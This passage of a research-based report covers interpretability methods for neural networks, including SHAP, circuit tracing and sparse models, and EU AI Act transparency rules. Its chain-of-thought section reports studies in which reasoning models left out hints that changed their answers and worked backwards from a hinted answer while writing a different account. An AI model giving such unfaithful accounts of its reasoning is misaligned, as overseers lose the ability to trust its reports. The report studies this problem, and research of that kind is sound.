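Even the lender's tiny network shows how an attribution can mislead. The applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 50,000 has a score of −2. With the same baseline as before, SHAP gives income an attribution of +2, which seems to imply that earning more would help. But another 10,000 euros of income would lower the score to −3. The attribution is positive because SHAP also includes the effect of income for someone without debts, for whom income raises the score considerably.

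The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, training ten networks on each. They tested whether each method could tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

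Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a response. This works only if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

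The theorem undermines the use of SHAP to understand a model, but the remedy doesn't require access to the model's internals. The theorem does not apply to counterfactual explanations, which anyone can check by running the model on the altered input.

### Reasoning that language models write out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This reasoning reads like a trace, and if it were faithful, people could follow how the model reached its answer without looking at its weights. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

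A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study two early reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers only 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

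Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases, and how a model was trained affected this rate more than its size did. For the least acknowledged kind of hint, the overall rate was 35.5%.

Newer models can do much better than the first results suggested, but not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so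 a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

A model can mention a hint and still misdescribe how it reached the answer, so checking for the mention is a weak test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to an intermediate value that would produce that answer. The same paper describes models that make a mistake in their written working and still give the right answer, so the written steps did not produce it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so a correct answer does not show that the written reasoning is faithful.

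Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader could at least tell which steps mattered. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times to see how often it still reached its original answer. In a geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because both raised the possibility of an error. One made no difference, while the other led the model to a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the chance of its original answer from about 52% to 94%.

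Other language models read the reasoning and picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Du and colleagues used only language models as judges, so people might do better, and they mostly studied small models solving math problems. They also found that reasoning on the hardest problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while reasoning on easy problems was more often unnecessary.

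### What a defender of understandability can say

The best defence of the understandability definition is that these explanations do not meet it, because a heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and a random one cannot help anyone predict what the network will do. On this view, the mistake was judging explanations by how clear or plausible they looked.

Some explanations do help people predict a model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people who made these predictions with and without explanations. LIME improved forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data. Explanations that compared a case with typical examples improved counterfactual simulation on both tabular data and text. *Position* (2026) recommends a similar test for language models, in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in a model's written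 reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Researchers can also train models to do better on this test.

But a tester can try only some of the possible inputs. A lender that tested its models only on people like A would never discover how the network treats B. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically even though one relies on sound reasoning and the other on fragile shortcuts. This is the strongest argument for traceability from these results, because someone who examined the mechanism might find the shortcut before it caused harm. An auditor who read the formula for h₁ in the lender's network could see that the network never approves anyone whose debts equal their income, without testing B.

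For larger networks, though, someone has to interpret each step, and that interpretation can also be false. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose between the masculine "el" and the feminine "la". Researchers find a unit that is active whenever the system chooses "el". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit could stand for "doctor", which would be a bias, or for "male", which would not. Even if the researchers can trace the whole computation, they won't know which it is until they test sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

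## How far the computation inside a neural network can now be traced

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field of mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It cites Chris Olah, who compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Every instruction in such a program can be read, but the names and comments that would explain it are missing.

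Researchers can record every weight and every intermediate result in a neural network, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They think the main obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity, not opacity. Trained networks are difficult to understand for the same reason.

### Features and circuits

The lender's network is fairly easy to read because its unit h₁ has a clear meaning, the amount by which income exceeds debts. In large networks, many units are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that this is partly due to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units. Two units can represent three concepts if "dog" activates only the left unit, "Tuesday" only the right one, and "tax" both. This works as long as dogs and Tuesdays rarely come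 up together, but it means the left unit is active for both dogs and taxes.

Researchers therefore look for features instead of units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a feature as any interpretable property that a network encodes, and formally as a direction in the space of its units' values. The feature for tax would be both units being active together. Features connected by weights form a circuit, the smallest part of a network that performs a given task.

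### Circuit tracing, step by step

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for diagramming the features that led a language model to its next token on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) develops the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model.

These models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of units like the lender's and process the information at each token.

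**Replacing the units.** Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using features that are easier to read. Training penalises it for activating many features at once. In symbols:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

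Here x is the model's state at layer ℓ, a holds the activity of that layer's features, and the W's are the transcoder's weights. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The reproduced output ŷ is the sum of contributions from the features of layer ℓ and all earlier layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

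The copy is imperfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. For the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

For a given prompt, researchers then add error terms that make up the difference between the copy and the original network, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

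**Building the graph.** The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

$$\text{influence}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where a is the activity of the source and w is the weight of the connection in the corrected copy. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming arrows, much as the lender's scorecard adds up its terms.

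Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes nine nodes in ten but reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers manually group features with similar roles.

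**Testing by intervention.** The graph describes the copy, which might work differently from the original model. Researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. In their introductory example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answers "Austin". The model could have worked out that the state is Texas or memorised a similar sentence.

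In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". There is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. The researchers grouped and labelled the features before they ran these interventions on the original model:

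| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "name a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "name a capital" | "Austin" weakens | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California", using features from a prompt about Oakland | | Sacramento |

The swap in the last row is the best evidence, because replacing Texas with California should not have produced Sacramento if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a much stronger intervention, which may mean that such features fit the circuit less naturally.

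### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their published examples a biased sample because they chose cases where the method had worked.

Some of the computation that can't be traced is in the error terms. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell how the text led to the refusal.

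Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap. Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature for the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention, whose patterns the graph does not explain. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made many of their graphs "essentially useless".

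The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes it matters that a feature was inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer about a familiar name, an investigator needs to know why those features were inactive.

The labels researchers give to features can be wrong too. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features involved in refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

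Finally, the copy and the original can respond differently to an intervention. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit using the current method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety.

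Other researchers can now check this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces these graphs for popular models with published weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Training networks with few connections

Developers can also train a network that is easier to interpret, instead of translating an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections and it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

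The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, fixing each removed unit at its average value. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's units badly damaged performance on its task, so the task depended on them.

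One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one unit that is active for any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies that mark's type to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

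Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close too many brackets, and that a very long list would dilute the average and make it close too few. Both mistakes occurred, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Ordinary tests might have missed these mistakes, because nothing about the task suggests that a list's length should matter.

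Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

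The circuits also take a lot of work to interpret. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and still spent about a researcher-day on each. The bracket circuit's main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

To apply the idea to existing models, researchers trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. They changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

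### The state of the field in 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

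This is the closest research has come to giving a meaning to every step of a language model's computation. The paper also concludes that a large fraction of all the parameters can be explained, but it counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. The fraction of nonzero weights that can be explained is a better measure, because a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would otherwise count as 99.9% explained before anyone examined it.

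Progress on the most capable models has been slower. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They think the gap may widen as models grow, because models may reason in ways that researchers cannot yet trace. One risk they list is that partial or incorrect understanding could give people false confidence.

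### Testing whether an account matches the network

To test a simple account of how a network works, researchers need more than matching outputs, since two procedures can give the same answers through different steps. The formal test is causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an algorithm abstracts a network if there is a map between their internal states under which interventions on one have the same effect as the matching interventions on the other.

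In practice researchers usually test this with swaps. They run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the values from another input, and do the same to the algorithm. The account passes if

$$\text{account}\big(x,\; V \leftarrow V(x')\big) = \text{network}\big(x,\; H \leftarrow H(x')\big)$$

for all pairs of inputs x and x′. V is an intermediate result in the account, and H is the part of the network that is supposed to hold it. The arrow means that V or H takes the value it would have had for x′. The share of swaps in which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Replacing Texas with California was an informal test of this kind.

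The bank clerk's rule shows what the test adds. The clerk predicts every decision of the lender's network by checking two conditions:

- Income exceeds debts by at least 10,000 euros.
- Income is at least three times debts minus 40,000 euros.

Someone might claim that the network checks the same conditions, the 10,000-euro one in h₁ and the other in h₂. Take applicant C, with an income of 100,000 euros and debts of 40,000, who meets both. For C, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 8, so the score is 4 and the network approves. Applicant A fails the condition assigned to h₂, and A's value for h₂ is 1. Now copy A's result into C's case:

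$$\text{clerk's rule: one condition fails} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse}$$
$$\text{network: } 2 \times 6 - 1 = 11 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approve}$$

The outputs differ, so the claim is false. Assigning the two conditions to the units the other way round also fails. The clerk can predict every decision, which is what understandability requires, but the rule does not describe how the network reaches them. A different account passes every swap because it is the network's formula in words: "two points for every 10,000 euros by which income exceeds debts, minus one point for every 10,000 euros by which income and debts together exceed 60,000".

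### Several accounts can fit the same network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that causal abstraction does not pick out one true account of each network, so a successful test does not settle how the network works. They trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which gives "yes" when exactly one of its two yes-or-no inputs is "yes".

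There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is "yes" and that the inputs are not both "yes", and another is to check for "yes, no" and "no, yes" separately. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

The same problem arose when the search started from the network instead of an algorithm. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. These explanations were incompatible, but the usual criteria gave no way to choose between them. The problem may well be worse in larger networks, which have more places to look for explanations, but nobody can list all the explanations there to check.

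Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. It could be good enough if people can use it to predict or control the network. Those who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their question, without singling out one level as the real mechanism. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge an account of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

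A common worry is that larger transcoders often split a general feature into many specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Pluralism is a good answer to this worry, because a pluralist can say that broad and narrow features are both real and serve different purposes.

But it is a weaker answer to the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description the same, and still found conflicting explanations of which intermediate results the network computes. Either explanation may do for an engineer who only wants to predict failures, but the lender has no basis for choosing between them if it wants to tell applicant A what the network actually computed before refusing the application.

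### A test that any account can pass

A more serious objection concerns the map between the account and the network. Because a network can spread one piece of information over many units, researchers usually transform its internal state before making a swap. Most use a linear map, which is like viewing the same state from a different angle. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if it can be arbitrarily complex.

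They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it, under a few assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that can produce it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the input from a state, compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and select a state that makes the network give the same answer. The map is then computing the algorithm, although the researchers attribute that computation to the network.

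In experiments, the maps succeeded even with networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate result, the order of the names. With a complicated map, it perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The heatmaps that looked convincing for networks with random weights failed in the same way.

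One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the name task, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

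Another reply is that a genuine match should hold for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Testing on new cases is a useful safeguard, and anyone who presents an account of a network could be asked to pass such a test, along with a control on random weights. But the test isn't sufficient, because in other experiments the complicated maps did work on inputs outside their training data.

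The objection applies less to the simplest sparse circuits. Gao and colleagues describe the quotation-mark circuit in terms of the network's own units and weights, so their description doesn't rely on a complicated map. But they say that fixing units at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

### How much traceability these methods provide

Any network already meets the recording demand. The new methods bear on the stricter demands, that every step has a meaning and that a person can work through the computation by hand:

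| Model | Does every step have a meaning? | Can a person work through it by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's network | Almost: h₂ has no familiar meaning | Yes |
| Small sparse language models | For many weights and a few simple tasks | Single circuits only |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | For some steps, on about a quarter of the prompts tried | No |

A person could follow the 9 connections of the quotation-mark circuit, far fewer than the roughly 100 operations at which people struggled in Slack and colleagues' experiment. But the circuit covers one task, with the rest of the network held at average values. A pruned graph for Haiku can have tens of thousands of arrows. Even a small graph describes a single prompt and contains error terms and attention patterns that someone has to copy from the original model, so nobody could use it to work out the answer to a different prompt.

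Circuit tracing therefore makes Haiku partly decomposable. It identifies some meaningful steps and tests them on the real model, but does not account for every step. An investigator could use it to show that a particular concept affected an output, as with Texas. Failing to find a concept in the graph would not prove that it had no effect, since it could be hidden in the error terms or the attention patterns.

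All of these methods also require access to the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights secret, outsiders cannot trace the computation themselves and have to rely on the company or on evaluators it gives access to.

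## What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires that people can "interpret" what a high-risk system produces, but it does not define the word or mention either definition by name. The definition that fits depends on who has to interpret what, and why.

### Interpreting an output

The Act divides most of its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company develops a credit model and sells it to the lender, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

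*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The lender's staff must therefore be able to interpret the output, but the article doesn't require that they can interpret the model or that applicant A can interpret either. How much transparency the staff need depends on their other duties under the Act, such as overseeing the system.

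The provider must also supply instructions for use, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and how to read its logs. The instructions must describe any technical features that supply information for explaining an output, and give deployers information that helps them interpret it. The Act requires these two items only "where applicable", which suggests that the drafters expected some high-risk systems to have no such features. But the general duty in Article 13 has no such exception, so a provider whose system has no such features would still have to make its outputs interpretable in some other way.

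Article 14 concerns human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, for example
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system.

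Nothing on this list requires an overseer to follow the computation. The reference to tools suggests that the drafters had in mind post-hoc explanations, which other software produces after the fact. The requirement that the interpretation be correct is the closest these articles come to demanding faithfulness. An overseer who relied on a heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights would not be interpreting the output correctly.

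Showing overseers more of the mechanism could even make it harder for them to guard against the over-reliance described in Article 14. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistaken price than people who had a black box.

For remote biometric identification, the Act requires at least two competent people to each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The two people can compare the faces themselves, so this check doesn't depend on an explanation of why the network matched them.

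The best evidence for a stricter reading, in which deployers must understand the system's mechanism, is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able "to understand how the AI system works". The recital then describes instructions that give clear information about the system's strengths, limitations and intended uses, include illustrative examples, and suit what deployers are likely to know. Such instructions could not convey a large network's computation. Recitals also do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, although courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

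Recital 27 describes transparency as developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", as quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the Act. The recital takes its principles from the 2019 ethics guidelines, which used "traceability" in two senses. Those principles are non-binding, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*. Article 12 also uses the word "traceability", but that article is about logs. Articles 13 and 14 do not use the word.

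### What a loan officer might need to know

Suppose one of the lender's loan officers receives applicant A's score of 1 from the small neural network. "Interpreting" this output could mean any of three things:

| What the officer knows | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score means | It is below the threshold of 2, and the instructions give the default rate among past borrowers with similar scores |
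| Why A got it | With 10,000 euros more income or about 3,333 euros less debt, A would have scored 2 |
| How the network computed it | h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |

The wording of Article 13 fits the first row most naturally. An officer who knows what a score means and how reliable it is can use it appropriately in most cases. The first row is also close to NIST's definition of interpretability, the meaning of an output to its user.

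Article 14 is a reason to ask for the second row as well. The officer has to be able to override the score, which is hard to do sensibly without knowing what the score depended on. If A had just paid off a loan that was still in the lender's records, the officer would need to know that the score depended on debt to see that the refusal was probably wrong.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires the third row. An officer could overrule the network because its data is out of date without knowing about h₁ and h₂. The two articles therefore fit understandability much better than traceability. But understandability includes predicting how a model will respond, and a provider could argue that the articles require less than that.

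### How the wording changed

EU legislators considered a version of Article 13 of the AI Act that put more emphasis on how a system produces its output. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, shows the European Commission's 2021 proposal beside the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The proposal calls deployers "users".

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act |
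|---|---|---|---|
| What transparency must achieve | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Providers and users can reasonably understand how the system functions | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| How far providers must go | An appropriate type and degree of transparency | All available technical means, in line with the recognised state of the art, to make the output interpretable | An appropriate type and degree of transparency |
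| What instructions must say about explanations | No separate item | How far the system can explain its decisions | Where applicable, which features help to explain its output |
| What overseers must understand | Capacities and limitations, "fully" | The relevant ones, "sufficiently" | The relevant ones, "properly" |

Under Parliament's version, users would have known in general how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The final article returned almost word for word to the Commission's proposal. An idea similar to Parliament's remains in Recital 72, which is not binding.

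This history counts against reading Article 13 as a traceability requirement, because the legislators considered Parliament's more demanding text and did not enact it. But Parliament's text did not require traceability either. Users had only to understand the system "reasonably" and know "generally" how it works. A loan officer could meet that standard by reading a short description of the lender's network, without following any of its arithmetic.

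The loss of the duty to use all available technical means mattered more. That duty would have become stricter as research advanced, and a regulator might eventually have asked why a provider had not used circuit tracing or a similar method. Under the final text, a provider can answer that its system is transparent enough for its deployers.

### When the rules apply

Articles 13 and 14, like Article 12, will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

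The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards meant to support the Act were late. The Future of Privacy Forum says the changes are targeted and leave the Act's core obligations unchanged, so the meaning of "interpret" is still open.

### Whether the Act requires explainable AI

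Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the proposed Act relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes. They rejected the views of some commentators, who thought that providers would have to replace black boxes with transparent models, and of others, who thought that explanation methods might be enough. They illustrated their argument with software that monitors students during exams.

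That argument was about the 2021 proposal, but most of it still applies because the final Article 13 is so similar. The final Act adds the item about features that help to explain an output and gives affected people a right to an explanation. A provider now has more reason to include an explanation method, but still has no explicit duty to include one.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, think this debate often starts from the wrong idea of transparency. Researchers in explainable AI tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, whereas in law it is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable or letting people contest a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the Act's requirements as engineering instructions.

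They distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives people good reasons to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. If the lender's network refuses a creditworthy applicant, an investigator deciding who is at fault has to know what the provider tested, what it told the lender and what the lender's staff did with the score. A full trace of the arithmetic would show none of this, but it could help to show that someone had tampered with the model.

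Gyevnar and colleagues call a system interpretable if a reasonably skilled person can understand, without any added explanation, how it derived its output from the input. This sense is close to traceability, and they think it is too narrow for the Act. If they are right, how much of a model's computation people should be able to follow under the law depends on what they need to do.

They also found that adding an explanation method to comply with the Act can complicate matters, because many such methods use AI and may themselves count as AI systems under the Act. If a lender's explanation software misleads the lender's staff while the credit model works properly, it is unclear whether the provider was careless in choosing the software. They wrote this about the draft, but the final Act also defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate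 outputs.

### A broad and a narrow sense

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes applying Article 13 by separating two senses of interpretability. In the broad sense, people understand a system's general workings and principles, for example which type of model it uses and how well it performs. In the narrow sense, they understand why it produced a particular output, for example which inputs would have to change to change the output.

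The narrow sense is close to understandability, since a counterfactual explanation can satisfy it. The broad sense concerns how a system works, but it is not traceability, because someone can know that the lender uses a neural network trained on past loans without being able to follow any step of its computation.

Schnurr concludes that the broad kind of information is generally enough for Article 13. Providers could build on model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. They would need models interpretable by design, or post-hoc explanations, only where nothing else could reduce a severe risk. For some uses, telling deployers how uncertain an output is might protect people better than explaining the output.

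Schnurr supports this reading by pointing out that the provider needs to give deployers only part of the technical documentation it prepares for regulators. More detail would not necessarily help deployers and could reveal trade secrets. Schnurr also argues that general information about a system can help people infer why it produced a specific output.

That last claim is doubtful for individual cases. The loan officer might learn from a model card that the network uses income and debt and is right 90% of the time, but could not work out from this whether income or debt had more to do with A's refusal. General information is enough if "interpret" means knowing what a score means, but often not if it means knowing why a particular applicant got it. Schnurr's reading would also be convenient for companies that sell AI systems. Some members of Schnurr's think tank, the Centre on Regulation in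 Europe, supported or contributed to the project, including Amazon and Microsoft, though the centre says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and technology between December 2024 and March 2025. One complained that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several said that explanations must suit the people who receive them, and one thought common tools like SHAP were too technical for most users.

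Some of the experts feared that unclear rules would lead companies to adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the regulation. This worry is realistic because misleading explanations can look convincing. But Dhaini and colleagues approached 50 people and interviewed only eight, which is a small sample. The interviews are better evidence that practitioners are confused about the Act than of what it means.

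### What standards could settle

Technical standards may settle the question before a court does. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets its requirements if the system conforms to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but those that do can expect fewer disputes with regulators. If the European standard on transparency, now in draft, includes a clear test for interpreting an output, many providers will probably treat that test as the meaning of Article 13.

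A single test would be hard to write, because the Act covers uses as different as exam monitoring and medical devices. Schnurr therefore recommends separate guidelines or standards for each area of risk. These would determine where people need the reasons for individual outputs, and whether a post-hoc explanation is enough or the model itself has to be readable. Some of the interviewed experts also wanted rules for specific sectors.

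Schnurr thinks the Act's references to interpreting outputs match NIST's sense of interpretability. A standard that adopted this sense could allow a black box with good instructions. If the standard instead used the word as Lipton's readers often do, for models that people can work through or understand part by part, it would require far more than the article it was meant to implement.

### Explanations for the person affected

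Article 86 gives people such as applicant A a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 13 and 14 do not help A directly, because A is neither a provider nor a deployer.

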